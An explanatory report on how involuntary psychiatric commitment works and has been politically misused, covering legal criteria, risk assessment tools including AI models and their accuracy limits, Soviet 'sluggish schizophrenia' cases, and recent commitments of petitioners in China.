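# AI risk assessment tools and the political misuse of involuntary commitment

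## What are involuntary commitment and risk assessment tools?

Involuntary commitment means holding a person in a psychiatric hospital without that person's consent. Most countries allow it in some form. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* (Lippi, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of seven Western countries, reports that Germany had 146,190 cases under guardianship law in 2011 and another 78,147 admissions under the mental health laws of its federal states. A risk assessment tool is any fixed procedure, from a paper checklist to an AI model, that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as attack a stranger, or to undergo something, such as a hospital admission. These tools are relevant to commitment because commitment laws often depend on whether a person is dangerous, and judging that requires a prediction.

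Some states, of which the Soviet Union is the best known, have also committed their critics by treating dissent as a symptom of mental illness and dissidents as a threat. There is no publicly documented case of a state committing a dissident because of an AI score. Whether that could happen depends on how commitment law works and what the tools calculate.

### Conditions and routes

In most legal systems, a diagnosis alone does not justify commitment. *Criteria, Procedures, and Future Prospects of Involuntary Treatment in Psychiatry* (Saya, Brugnoli and colleagues, 2019), a review of laws around the world, found that the laws also require a need for treatment, dangerousness, or both. These requirements rest on two old ideas about the state: *parens patriae*, its duty to step in for citizens who cannot protect their own interests, and police power, its duty to keep everyone safe.

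The UN General Assembly's *Principles for the Protection of Persons with Mental Illnesses* (1991) allow involuntary commitment on grounds of either danger or need for treatment. A qualified practitioner must find that the person has a mental illness and that there is a "serious likelihood of immediate or imminent harm" to the patient or others. Alternatively, the practitioner may find that the person is severely ill, has impaired judgement, and without admission would deteriorate seriously or miss treatment that only a hospital can give. Spain, for example, does not require proof of dangerousness. *Legislative differences in compulsory mental health care for children and adolescents* reports that danger is a condition for committing minors in 71% of the European countries surveyed, and need for treatment in 29%.

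The dangerousness criterion is the legal test that allows commitment when a person seems dangerous to self or others, and its wording is still changing. In England and Wales, the *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) will allow detention only if "serious harm may be caused" without it and the "nature, degree and likelihood of the harm" justify it. The clause is not yet in force, and according to guidance from Camden Council, a London local authority, the main changes will take effect no earlier than 2027. The clause raises the threshold for detention and also adds "likelihood" to the statute, which is what a risk tool estimates. United States federal policy is moving toward easier commitment. The White House's *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), an executive order aimed mainly at homelessness, promises states help in adopting "maximally flexible" commitment standards. State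 law still determines who can be committed, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green noted in *Executive Order 14321 at One Year*, so the order works mostly through funding.

There are three routes to involuntary commitment, and Lippi and colleagues give examples of each. The civil route usually starts with a doctor or a relative. In Italy, two doctors certify the need, the mayor issues a decree, and a judge validates it within forty-eight hours. The order lasts seven days, and doctors can seek to renew it weekly. In France, a relative or other trusted person applies in writing, two doctors certify the need, and the hospital director orders the admission, which a judge must validate before the twelfth day.

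Officials start the police or administrative route. A French prefect, the state's local representative, can order admission on a single medical certificate for someone whose mental disorder requires care and who threatens others' safety or disturbs public order. Public order is a much looser criterion than danger, and a protest can disturb it. English police can take a person to a "place of safety" for assessment and keep them there for 24 hours, or 36 at most. German police can also begin an emergency detention, but a local court must confirm it within 24 hours.

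In the criminal route, if a court finds at trial that a defendant was not responsible because of a mental disorder, it can order compulsory treatment instead of punishment. Germany can then hold the person for as long as a risk of further offending remains. In England, a court can add a restriction order, which gives the Ministry of Justice a say over discharge and sets no end date for the detention. Italy limits detention to the maximum sentence for the original offence.

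### Why commitment is open to misuse

Commitment for dangerousness is based on what a person might do in the future, which the person cannot disprove. A criminal trial mostly concerns past events, so a defendant can answer with an alibi. Even a year without incident on the ward does not settle whether the person is dangerous, because the hospital can always attribute the good behavior to the confinement. Critics cited in *Compulsory admissions of patients with mental disorders*, a survey of 40 European countries, object that the dangerousness criterion allows states to detain people unlikely to become dangerous in the hope of catching the few who will.

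The forecast also rests on expert opinion. No blood test confirms schizophrenia, so a judge who doubts a psychiatrist has little to rely on except another psychiatrist's opinion. If the profession's categories are loose enough, a sincere opinion can still serve the state. Soviet doctors, for example, could diagnose "sluggish schizophrenia" in patients who had neither hallucinations nor delusions. In *Rift Changed U.S. Psychiatry*, Psychiatric News quotes the legal scholar Richard Bonnie, who concludes that psychiatric discretion needs set criteria and independent outside review.

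Involuntary commitment can also lack a fixed end date. Van Voren (2016), who had spent 35 years researching and campaigning against these practices, writes in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* that commitment suits governments because "hospitalisation has no end", so they can hold a person for as long as that person's views remain inconvenient. The editorial *Political abuse of psychiatry in authoritarian systems* adds that few people question the length of a hospital stay, because discharge looks like a medical decision. Time limits depend partly on legislation. Italy's civil orders expire after a week unless renewed, while Spanish law sets no maximum for a civil commitment and relies on periodic reports to the court.

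Unlike prison, commitment also spares a government from answering its critics, because the government can dismiss their opinions as symptoms of illness. *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China* notes this advantage and adds that a hospital looks "gentler" to the world. Van Voren finds that governments often did not use commitment to avoid a trial. Dictatorships tend to follow their own rules closely, and many dissidents went through the same procedures as any other defendant, so complete paperwork is weak evidence that a commitment was genuine. Shortcuts were more typical of brief commitments in the provinces.

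### What counts as political misuse

Van Voren defines political abuse of psychiatry as the misuse of diagnosis, treatment and detention to obstruct the fundamental rights of individuals or groups. This report defines political misuse of commitment slightly more narrowly, as using psychiatric diagnosis, detention or treatment to silence or punish someone for their views, complaints or activism.

Political misuse of commitment differs in purpose from several things that can look identical to the patient. A psychiatrist who mistakes an eccentric person for a psychotic one has made an error, perhaps a terrible one, but without a political aim. Relatives who have someone declared ill to get hold of their property commit what van Voren calls "economic abuse". Ordinary care also involves coercion. Shah and Basu (2010), in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, list forced admission, forced treatment,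 seclusion, restraint and compulsory outpatient care, all of which the law may permit for patients whom nobody wants to silence. According to *In the shadow of the parades*, a German study of East German psychiatry, the profession is expected both to treat the ill and to keep order, even in democracies. Historians have found no sign that East Germany systematically used psychiatry to persecute opponents, but hospitals there admitted or confined mentally ill people without medical need around public events. This was an abuse for the sake of order, and it falls outside the definition unless the patients' views were the reason.

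A dissident may also be mentally ill. In 1989 a four-person team interviewed people whom Soviet hospitals had recently released after diagnosing schizophrenia or other major illnesses. In the Psychiatric News article *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive*, team member and psychiatrist William Carpenter said the team thought none of them had a psychotic illness, though some seemed to have more minor symptoms. Those symptoms would not be enough to defend the hospitalizations, because many people with minor symptoms are never confined to a locked ward.

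The test for political misuse is therefore why the authorities committed the person. It asks whether they would have committed someone with the same symptoms and otherwise the same behaviour who had not been politically active. Under Principle 4 of the UN principles, nonconformity with a community's political values may never be a determining factor in a diagnosis. A separate clause forbids discrimination by political opinion in applying any of the principles, which would bar a government from singling out its critics among people who are mentally ill.

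### Four kinds of risk tool

For most of psychiatry's history, evaluators predicted danger using unaided clinical judgement, deciding for themselves what to consider and how to combine it. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* contrasts this with two stricter methods, and newer software has added two more.

An actuarial tool uses a fixed set of items with fixed weights. One instrument has 12 risk factors, each worth a set number of points. The evaluator adds up the points and compares the total with results from earlier groups. Many items are facts about the past that treatment can't change, such as age at first offence. Gooding and Maker (2024), in *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law*, repeat an old objection from the legal scholar Bernadette McSherry that the score places a person in a group, but nobody can tell where in the group that person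 belongs. If 30 in 100 people with a given score reoffended, the tool does not identify which 30. Judges may still interpret "high risk" as a fact about the individual defendant.

Structured professional judgement gives clinicians a fixed set of factors to rate but leaves the conclusion to them. The HCR-20, among the most widely used of these instruments, has 20 factors covering a person's history, present clinical state and future management. The clinician reads the records, interviews the person and rates each factor. The clinician then uses the ratings to write what *Does Risk Formulation Help Independent Review Board Decisions on Release of Prisoners?* describes as a formulation, an account of what might trigger violence and how to prevent it, and usually judges the risk to be low, moderate or high. The clinician can take account of a new job or a supportive sister, but this discretion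 can also introduce bias, as *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* observes.

To build a machine-learned model, developers supply past records together with an outcome label, the recorded event they want to predict, and a computer adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit. Gooding and Maker describe experiments that combine social, judicial and psychiatric data from patient registries to decide who should receive "early intervention". They also discuss monitoring through phones and other sensors, which would make assessment continuous instead of limited to appointments. A machine-learned model will use any pattern that improves its predictions. Some of those patterns are proxies, recorded facts that stand in for others, as police contact may stand in for activism. When a model uses hundreds of variables, it can be hard for the person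 concerned, or their lawyer, to find out which ones affected the result.

A language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, can pull risk factors out of case notes or suggest ratings for an existing instrument. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study, compares AI models with human experts on one such instrument, the HCR-20. A model that drafts clinical notes can also affect a risk score without producing one, because the next psychiatrist, judge or scoring program will read its wording in the file. After the same interview, it could describe a man as "hostile and preoccupied with officials" or as "angry about losing his flat".

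### Measuring accuracy

A risk assessment tool marks a person as high risk when their score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. If 40 of 1,000 hypothetical patients leaving a secure hospital will be violent within a year, the base rate, or the share of the group for whom the event occurs, is 4%. This is roughly realistic. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* cites 3,000 to 4,500 violent reoffences per 100,000 person-years after discharge from forensic care, or about 3 to 4.5 a year for every hundred people.

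| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 192 | 222 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 768 | 778 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, 768 out of 960, or 80%. Both sound respectable. But someone facing commitment needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who turn out to be real cases. Here it is 30 out of 222, or 13.5%. More than six in seven of the flagged patients would have harmed nobody. In general:

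positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violent patients. Suppose a higher threshold flags 20 of the 40 violent patients and only 48 of the others. The positive predictive value rises to 29%, but the tool now misses half of the violent patients. To set the threshold, a hospital or police force has to judge whether it is worse to miss violent patients or to flag people who would not be violent, and data alone cannot settle that.

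The base rate matters even more. Suppose a tool developed on discharged patients is used, at its original threshold, on a crowd in which 4 people in 1,000 will be violent. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 3 of those 4 and about 199 of the rest, so only about 1.5% of the people it flags will be violent (its positive predictive value). A tool that is somewhat useful in a forensic hospital can therefore be nearly worthless for people outside it.

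Researchers often summarise a tool by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random real case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Plotting the invented tool's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at the two thresholds, and joining the points with straight lines, gives an AUROC of about 0.81. AUROC is useful for comparing tools because it does not depend on the base rate, but for the same reason it cannot show how likely a flag is to be right.

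All these measures compare a tool's predictions with an outcome label, so they are only as good as that label. The label might be violence or past commitment. A model trained on past commitment learns to predict whom officials commit, whether or not the commitment was justified. If police in a Chinese district regularly committed petitioners, people who take grievances about local officials to higher authorities, a model that flagged petitioners could score very well on sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUROC, because every flagged petitioner whom the police then committed would count as a correct prediction.

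## How did the Soviet Union use psychiatry against dissidents?

From about 1960 until the late 1980s, the Soviet Union routinely committed dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. The best-known cases went through the criminal courts, which found the defendant too ill to answer for a political offence. A larger, mostly anonymous group was sent directly to local hospitals on the word of a doctor, a relative or the police.

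There were isolated earlier cases. In *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011), van Voren describes Konstantin Päts, the former president of Estonia, whom the authorities held in a psychiatric hospital in Kazan from 1941 to 1956. His supposed symptoms included repeatedly claiming to be the president of Estonia. Sergei Pisarev, a Party official, was held in a similar hospital in Leningrad after criticising the secret police. He campaigned against the practice after his release in 1955, and a Central Committee commission agreed that political abuse was taking place, but its report was shelved.

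### From arrest to special hospital

Human Rights Watch's 1990 report *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* describes the usual sequence. Prosecutors or the KGB, the security service, arrested a dissident for "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" (Article 70 of the Russian criminal code) or for slandering the Soviet state (Article 190-1). The investigator then sent the prisoner for a psychiatric examination. The law allowed this only if investigators had enough evidence that the prisoner had committed an act dangerous to the public, so they had settled the question of danger before the psychiatrists began. Soviet law treated every crime as socially dangerous, and the courts treated political crimes as especially so. Someone who had typed out a leaflet was therefore dangerous by definition, without anyone having to predict violence.

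The examination usually took place at the Serbsky Institute of Forensic Psychiatry in Moscow, where a separate department handled political cases. A commission of psychiatrists decided whether the prisoner was too ill to be held legally responsible. In theory defendants could name their own experts, but nobody offered them the opportunity, and prisoners in isolation had little chance of finding one themselves. Other psychiatrists rarely contradicted the result. Van Voren explains that Soviet psychiatry had an informal ranking of institutions, and doctors at lower-ranked ones had to accept diagnoses from those ranked higher.

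A court then held a perfunctory hearing, normally without the defendant, whose presence the law did not require. An American delegation asked patients about this in 1989, and all but one had missed their trials. The judge ordered indefinite compulsory treatment in a special psychiatric hospital. The interior ministry ran these hospitals, often in former tsarist prisons. Commissions were supposed to review each patient twice a year, and the reviews usually took less than ten minutes. To leave, a patient needed the doctors' recommendation and a court's approval.

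Detention was formally indefinite, but its length may have depended on the charge. The psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin examined seventeen victims or potential victims and found that people charged with slander (Article 190-1) usually stayed about three years, while those charged with agitation (Article 70) stayed seven or more. The maximum prison sentences for these offences were three and seven years. The sample was small and consisted of people who had sought help from a critic of the system. Still, there is no medical reason why people charged with agitation should take longer to recover than people charged with slander.

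General Pyotr Grigorenko, one of the most prominent dissidents, went through this procedure after his arrest in Tashkent. A local professor examined him and declared him sane. The authorities then hastily flew him to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute declared him mentally ill. He spent 1970 to 1973 in the special hospital at Chernyakhovsk, in the Kaliningrad region. When van Voren visited in 2006, a nurse who had worked there in those years praised the general's intellect and manners, but it had apparently never occurred to her to ask why such a man was there.

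*„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“* (Schacht, 2023), a German-language history of the Soviet diagnosis, quotes at length from the mathematician Leonid Plyushch's account of his own examination. Plyushch asked for objective tests in a hospital and for a psychiatrist whom he or his wife trusted to be present. The head of the commission, Andrei Snezhnevsky, replied that brain recordings, psychological tests and biochemistry proved nothing. He was right, which meant that Plyushch could dispute only the commission's opinion.

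### Sluggish schizophrenia

Snezhnevsky was the most powerful psychiatrist in the Soviet Union. He edited the main journal, and his students held the key posts at the Serbsky Institute and in the health ministry. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, Western psychiatrists were narrowing the diagnosis of schizophrenia to its most severe forms during the 1960s and 1970s. Snezhnevsky's Moscow school kept the diagnosis broad enough to include people who had never been psychotic.

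He taught that schizophrenia was far more common than doctors had thought, because it could begin with mild symptoms and progress only later. Patients with the "sluggish" form could function almost normally. Some merely seemed neurotic. Others overrated their own importance and had grandiose ideas about reforming society, and their listed symptoms included "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance".

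A patient could hardly refute such a diagnosis, since looking healthy was consistent with being ill. In a 1987 newspaper interview, Marat Vartanyan, a leading Soviet psychiatrist, said that such a person might be cleverer and better informed than the interviewer, and would seem healthy until somebody raised his favourite subject. For a dissident, that subject was politics. Vartanyan confirmed that hospitals held hundreds of people with this diagnosis. His colleague Andrei Mukhin said they were held because they were spreading their "pathological reformist ideas among the masses".

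Snezhnevsky probably did not invent the category for the KGB. Clinical research on mild schizophrenia had begun in Moscow by 1924, as *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* recounts. Schacht traces the word "sluggish" to another Soviet psychiatrist, Grunia Sukhareva, who used it to describe how slowly the illness advanced. Snezhnevsky turned that description of pace into a separate kind of schizophrenia. Schacht thinks it unlikely that he did so to lock up healthy people. In a country with independent courts and doctors, she argues, psychiatrists would have debated his scheme like any other classification.

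A later change to the diagnostic manual is harder to explain innocently. When foreigners objected to sluggish schizophrenia, Soviet psychiatrists answered that it was the same as "latent schizophrenia", which the World Health Organization (WHO) listed in its International Classification of Diseases. In both the English and Russian texts of that entry, the WHO advised against general use of the category and acknowledged that nobody had produced a generally acceptable description of it. Schacht compared these texts with the version that the Soviet health ministry published for its own doctors in 1983, and found that the ministry had removed the warnings, added "sluggish" to the title and created five subtypes, four of them labelled "sluggish".

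One of the new subtypes was "paranoial", a word Soviet guidance from 1970 had used for patients who pursued a "just" cause, wrote endless complaints, carefully filed their correspondence and kept intensive diaries. Peaceful Soviet dissidents did much the same, since writing letters of complaint was one of the few forms of protest open to them. A provincial doctor who consulted the 1983 manual could not have known that psychiatrists elsewhere did not recognise the category.

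This breadth allowed sincere and cynical doctors to reach the same result. In the mid-1990s the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko helped study sixty former victims and found that colleagues and even friends had signed the original diagnoses. She concluded that the victims had been healthy enough to stay at home, but that she could have written the same diagnoses herself. Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute, by contrast, told Polish television in 2001 that the KGB had expected doctors to do as it asked and that "we knew what they expected".

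Van Voren believes that a core group of psychiatrists understood what they were doing, while many others could think of no explanation except mental illness for why someone would give up career and family for an idea. Doctors also had reasons not to question the diagnoses. The state employed all of them, and Koryagin remembered officials in Siberia telling him what illness a suspect had and calling the examination a tedious formality. Some doctors, including Koryagin, refused to cooperate.

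Two outside researchers, Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran, read 64 articles on schizophrenia from two years of the main Soviet journal and concluded that many patients with depression, anxiety or personality disorders could be diagnosed with sluggish schizophrenia. A WHO study of several countries had already found that psychiatrists in Moscow diagnosed schizophrenia unusually broadly.

Serbsky researchers also seem to have judged danger partly by how energetically a patient pursued his ideas. In one study, they recommended an ordinary hospital for patients with "delusional ideas of reform" who were not very active and whose behaviour did not match their statements. In another, they found a patient's "social dangerousness" so extreme that they recommended a special hospital. By this reasoning, a dissident who acted on his beliefs was more dangerous than one who only talked.

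### The civil route and the register

The authorities could commit someone without a criminal charge. An instruction of 10 October 1961 on urgent hospitalization covered mentally ill people who posed a "social danger". In 1971 prosecutors, police and health officials replaced it with a similar one. *"Urgent Hospitalization", '71* (1972), an article in the dissidents' underground bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, gives excerpts. If a mentally ill person was manifestly dangerous, doctors could hospitalize them without their relatives' agreement, and police had to help if anyone resisted.

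The 1971 instruction looks fairly careful on paper, although no judge took part. It excluded people who were merely neurotic or had difficult characters, and those whose illness was not obvious. The doctor had to sign a detailed written explanation. Three psychiatrists had to examine the patient within a day, and a commission had to do so again at least once a month. Doctors had little reason to count calm behaviour in a patient's favour, because the instruction warned that dangerous illness could coexist with "outwardly correct behaviour and dissimulation".

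Officials could also ignore these rules. *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (Reddaway, 1989), a political scientist's testimony to a US commission, describes a case that the government newspaper Izvestiya had just uncovered. Three weeks before the elections of March 1989, a local Party secretary phoned a deputy police chief to complain that Yu. I. Sobolev, a former timber-yard director, was voicing undesirable ideas at an election meeting. The policeman phoned a psychiatrist, who wrote the hospital order without seeing Sobolev. The hospital found Sobolev normal. The psychiatrist explained to the reporter that he had been given an order.

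Hospitals also helped clear the streets before public events. In 1971 the director of the psychiatric hospital in Tomsk told his staff to expect many patients on 4–7 November, around the anniversary of the revolution. He said they would all have "paranoid schizophrenia" and that the staff were to accept every one. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, the KGB chairman Yuri Andropov reported plans for the "preventive isolation" of mentally ill people with aggressive intentions. As in East Germany, the aim may often have been to keep public order rather than to silence anyone's views.

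The Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of Psychiatry, Krasnodar KGB report* (2016) reproduces a secret 1969 report that gives an idea of whom security officials considered dangerous. In it, the KGB in the southern region of Krasnodar described more than 180 mentally ill people who had come to its attention in two years. Some had threatened or attacked officials. Others had visited foreign embassies to ask for asylum, and one man wanted to set up councils to supervise the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. The report also describes people who had murdered relatives. Andropov forwarded the report to the Politburo, which in January 1970 ordered proposals for the detection, registration, treatment and, in certain cases, isolation of the mentally ill. The next five-year plan included 114 new psychiatric hospitals with 43,800 beds.

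Krasnodar had a real shortage of beds, with 3,785 for the 11,000 to 12,000 people who, according to local health officials, needed one. The KGB's proposal was not an order to hospitalize healthy critics, but it assumed that the political cases were ill and recommended the same measures for them as for murderers.

After leaving hospital, patients went onto a psychiatric register, which the police knew about. Being on it restricted some of their rights and often made it hard to find work, a difficulty that could last for years. The health ministry's chief psychiatrist said that 5.6 million people were on the register in early 1988, but Reddaway cites a State Statistics Committee figure of 10.4 million for the same date. Dissidents were a tiny part of either number, and nobody could have identified them from the register alone because their diagnoses used the same terms as everyone else's.

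### How many people were affected?

Nobody knows how many people the Soviet Union committed for political reasons, and the available figures count different things. Human Rights Watch reports that for many years before 1986 the number of known political prisoners in psychiatric detention stayed between 200 and 300. That figure includes only people detained at any one time whose names had reached the outside world. A researcher at the Serbsky Institute counted 370 people charged under the two main political articles whom investigators had sent to the institute's political department since 1961. He conceded that the true number might be higher, because dissidents also faced other charges, such as hooliganism.

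The International Association on the Political Use of Psychiatry, a campaign group, had detailed information on more than a thousand victims. Van Voren concludes from this that there were thousands. He thinks even more people, whose names the dissident movement did not know, spent shorter periods in hospital after complaining about officials or quarrelling with local authorities. That seems plausible, given how casually officials dealt with Sobolev, but it is an estimate about cases that few people recorded.

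*Is there a resumption of political psychiatry in the former Soviet Union?* (van Voren, 2014) estimates that doctors declared about a third of political prisoners mentally ill. At a 1976 meeting, the KGB told its East German counterpart that the figure was 50% for people arrested on the two main political charges in 1973 and 1974. Snezhnevsky told a Honolulu newspaper in 1977 that most people who acted against Soviet power were mentally healthy and in prison (relayed in NZPA-Reuter, *Psycho-torture claims 'more propaganda'*). He meant this as a denial, but it is consistent with van Voren's estimate.

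### Why not simply hold trials?

Commitment discredited critics and had no fixed end date. It also spared prosecutors the work of building a case in court, and it let hospital staff control patients with drugs. Defendants were usually absent from their own hearings, so they could not make speeches there.

Ideology made the practice easier to justify, because if Soviet society was the best possible, opposing it looked irrational. In a 1959 speech, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that people who called for opposition to communism were clearly not in a normal mental state. *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China* points out that Khrushchev and his successors were also less comfortable with open repression than Stalin had been, so hospitals suited them better than labour camps.

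Sending dissidents to hospitals may also have lowered the number of political convictions. At the 1976 meeting, the KGB presented a fall in these convictions as proof that Soviet society was becoming more stable. Courts did not convict people they found not responsible, so each commitment kept a case out of that figure. However, there is no evidence that anyone chose hospitals for this reason, and most critics were never sent to one. Andropov reported that between 1971 and 1974 the KGB had persuaded 63,108 people "by various means" to give up anti-Soviet behaviour.

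### How the practice ended

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent the West copies of psychiatric reports on six people whom the authorities had committed. He asked foreign psychiatrists to discuss the subject at their next world congress. According to Time's *Asylums or Prisons?*, 44 British psychiatrists studied the papers and concluded that four of the six seemed to have no symptoms that required treatment, and that the other two had shown none for many years. A Soviet court imprisoned Bukovsky for passing on the documents.

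The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), the international federation of psychiatric societies, took no action on the dissidents' appeal at its congress in Mexico City that year. Snezhnevsky called the appeal a "cold war maneuver" and kept it off the agenda. According to The New York Review of Books, the Soviet delegation had threatened to walk out, and it had allies among the Western psychiatrists who led the congress.

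In January 1977 Alexander Podrabinek and other activists founded the Working Commission to Investigate the Use of Psychiatry for Political Purposes. Its psychiatrists examined people who feared commitment and wrote reports that could help them if the police came. The commission documented more than 400 cases and sent its bulletins to the West and to Soviet officials, whom it invited to correct any mistakes. It also publicised ongoing cases, and in the spring of 1978 it protested on behalf of Yevgeny Nikolayev. A Chronicle of Current Events' *In the Psychiatric Hospitals, May 1978* (1978) records that he developed a tremor in his left hand after weeks of injections in an ordinary Moscow hospital. By July 1981 the authorities had imprisoned, exiled or driven abroad all the commission's members.

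The next WPA congress met in Honolulu in 1977. To prepare for it, the Soviet health ministry drafted counter-arguments and sent psychiatrists to four allied countries to agree on a common position, according to a secret report in the Bukovsky Archive's *World Psychiatric Congress* (2017). Delegates still narrowly passed a resolution of censure, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Psychiatry* described a few days later. Western societies spent the next several years asking for explanations of individual cases and received only superficial answers. In January 1983, with expulsion likely, the Soviet society resigned from the WPA and complained of slander.

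Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the authorities quietly released about 70 activists in 1986 and 1987. They released another 30 to 40 over the next two years, during and after negotiations over the American visit. A new statute in 1988 allowed patients to appeal against civil commitment, eventually to a court. The interior ministry began transferring special hospitals to the health ministry, though the staff and methods stayed the same. Officials also removed about 736,000 people from the register.

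In October 1989 the WPA readmitted the Soviet society by 291 votes to 45, on condition that it accept an inspection within a year. The society first had to acknowledge that psychiatric abuse had occurred for political reasons. Its psychiatrists resisted this acknowledgment to the end, and a Foreign Ministry official, Yury Reshetov, negotiated the wording with Western delegates.

Outside pressure alone did not end the practice. For fifteen years after Bukovsky's appeal, the known number of political prisoners in psychiatric hospitals barely changed, and the government responded mainly with propaganda, the arrest of the Working Commission and withdrawal from the WPA. The government's priorities changed in the mid-1980s. Reddaway says the Foreign Ministry pushed for reform because it had spent nearly three years trying to improve the country's human rights image in the West, and psychiatric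 abuse was one of the worst parts of that image. The leaders of Soviet psychiatry, who had no such incentive, obstructed reform wherever they could.

But without the campaign, the Foreign Ministry would have had much less damage to repair. The best explanation is that pressure made the practice harmful to the country's standing abroad, and Gorbachev's government, unlike its predecessors, cared about that harm. This would also explain why the reforms were uneven. Police and doctors committed Sobolev, who was unknown abroad, while the American delegation was in the country. Reddaway suspected that Moscow had told local officials to avoid criminal commitments in political cases and to release anyone whose name leaked out. He warned that the system could restart under a more repressive leader.

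Political commitments almost disappeared after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but the profession's leaders in Russia largely kept their positions. Most of them later withdrew the admission of systematic abuse and spoke instead of isolated cases of "hyperdiagnosis". In April 2021 the WPA congratulated Anatoly Smulevich on his ninetieth birthday and thanked him for his contribution to psychiatry. Van Voren pointed out in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) that Smulevich had been one of the main researchers behind that diagnosis.

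## Are dissidents still committed in China and Russia?

China and Russia both still commit dissidents. In China, most are people who complained about officials, and police take them to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, usually without going through a court. Russian judges order compulsory treatment for some defendants in political cases, though for a much smaller share than Soviet judges did. Neither government publishes figures on such commitments, so the available numbers cover only cases that victims, relatives, lawyers or campaigners have made public.

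### What Chinese psychiatrists wrote

Some of the best evidence about China comes from its own psychiatrists. *Dangerous Minds* (2002), Robin Munro's report for Human Rights Watch, draws on Chinese textbooks, journal articles and police reference works on forensic psychiatry. These were written for colleagues, so there was no reason to invent abuses in them, and they described "political cases" as an ordinary part of the workload. Munro found that such cases made up roughly 15% of forensic psychiatric cases in the 1980s and about 5% in the early 1990s, before a campaign against the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong increased the number again.

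One diagnosis in this literature was "litigation mania", a paranoid illness that supposedly drove people to complain repeatedly. European psychiatrists had described something similar in the nineteenth century, so Chinese police did not invent it. But people also complain repeatedly when officials seize their land and ignore their complaints, so the behavior alone is not evidence of illness. The Soviet "paranoial" subtype had the same flaw.

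Munro also found that speech itself could count as dangerous, as it did in Soviet law. A 1990 Chinese police encyclopedia listed the kinds of mentally ill people police should take into custody. Along with people who attacked others, the list included "political maniacs", who shouted reactionary slogans, wrote reactionary letters or made speeches against the government.

Police had their own hospitals for such patients. According to Mou and Gardner's *Drugged and Detained* (2022), a report for the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, the government established a network of these hospitals in 1988 under the name Ankang, which means "peace and health". It built fewer than thirty, so police also used civilian hospitals. Campaigners now call any political use of a Chinese psychiatric ward "Ankang". Ordinary Chinese speakers also have a phrase for it, roughly "to be mentally-illed", which even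 the state broadcaster's website used in a headline in 2010.

### The Mental Health Law and its gaps

Until 2012, Chinese police could send a suspect to an Ankang hospital indefinitely without outside approval. Two reforms were supposed to end this. The Mental Health Law, which took effect in 2013, made voluntary admission the rule. A hospital may hold someone against their will only if they have a severe mental disorder and have harmed themselves or others, or are in danger of doing so. A registered psychiatrist must examine them face to face, and the hospital must release them if the psychiatrist finds no severe disorder. Under a revised Criminal Procedure Law, a criminal suspect can now be committed only after a violent act, a psychiatric evaluation and a court hearing.

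The exception for danger is broad. Relatives, employers and local police can bring someone in for assessment on the ground that the person is or might become violent, so officers who want a petitioner off the street can themselves claim that he is dangerous. The law sets no diagnostic standards for psychiatrists, and no judge has to approve a civil commitment. In criminal cases, police can place a suspect who has "exhibited violent behaviour" under temporary protective measures while waiting for the court, with no time limit.

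If a hospital admitted someone as a danger to others, the patient's guardian cannot insist on discharge. The hospital must initiate it by re-examining the patient and finding that the danger has passed. In 2016 police took Wang Haiying, a petitioner from Guangdong, to a psychiatric ward before a G20 summit. Her two daughters and son-in-law told the hospital that she was not seriously ill and that the family did not consent. Staff answered that they were keeping her on police orders. The next day her husband broke into her room, and she escaped after he scuffled with the guards.

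### Ninety-nine people

To check whether the reforms had worked, Mou and Gardner documented 144 commitments of 99 people between 2015 and 2021, in 109 hospitals across 21 provinces and regions. They interviewed few of these people themselves. Most of the material came from interviews posted online by Civil Rights and Livelihood Watch, a Chinese group that has gathered more than 800 cases since 2006.

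Eighty of the 99 people were petitioners and 14 were activists. Only four of the 144 commitments were to police-run Ankang hospitals. Many interviews left out some details, so each percentage below covers only the commitments for which Mou and Gardner had the relevant information.

| What happened | Share of commitments | Commitments with information |
|---|---|---|
| Police arranged the commitment | 89% | 136 |
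| Nobody carried out a psychiatric evaluation | 66% | 102 |
| Staff forced the person to take medication | 77% | 122 |
| Family and friends could neither visit nor call | 76% | 127 |
| Staff tied the person to a bed | 60% | 86 |
| Staff or other patients beat the person | 25% | 85 |
| Staff gave electroconvulsive therapy | 14% | 84 |

The missing evaluations are the clearest breach of the law, and gaps in the data do little to change that finding. Doctors skipped the evaluation in about 67 of the 102 cases with information on it. Even if they properly evaluated the patient in all 42 other cases, they skipped it in almost half of the 144. But campaigners look for abuses, so these percentages cannot show how often Chinese hospitals break the rules in general. Mou and Gardner also had no way to judge anyone's mental health. They could say only that nothing in the material suggested a history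 of severe illness or violence.

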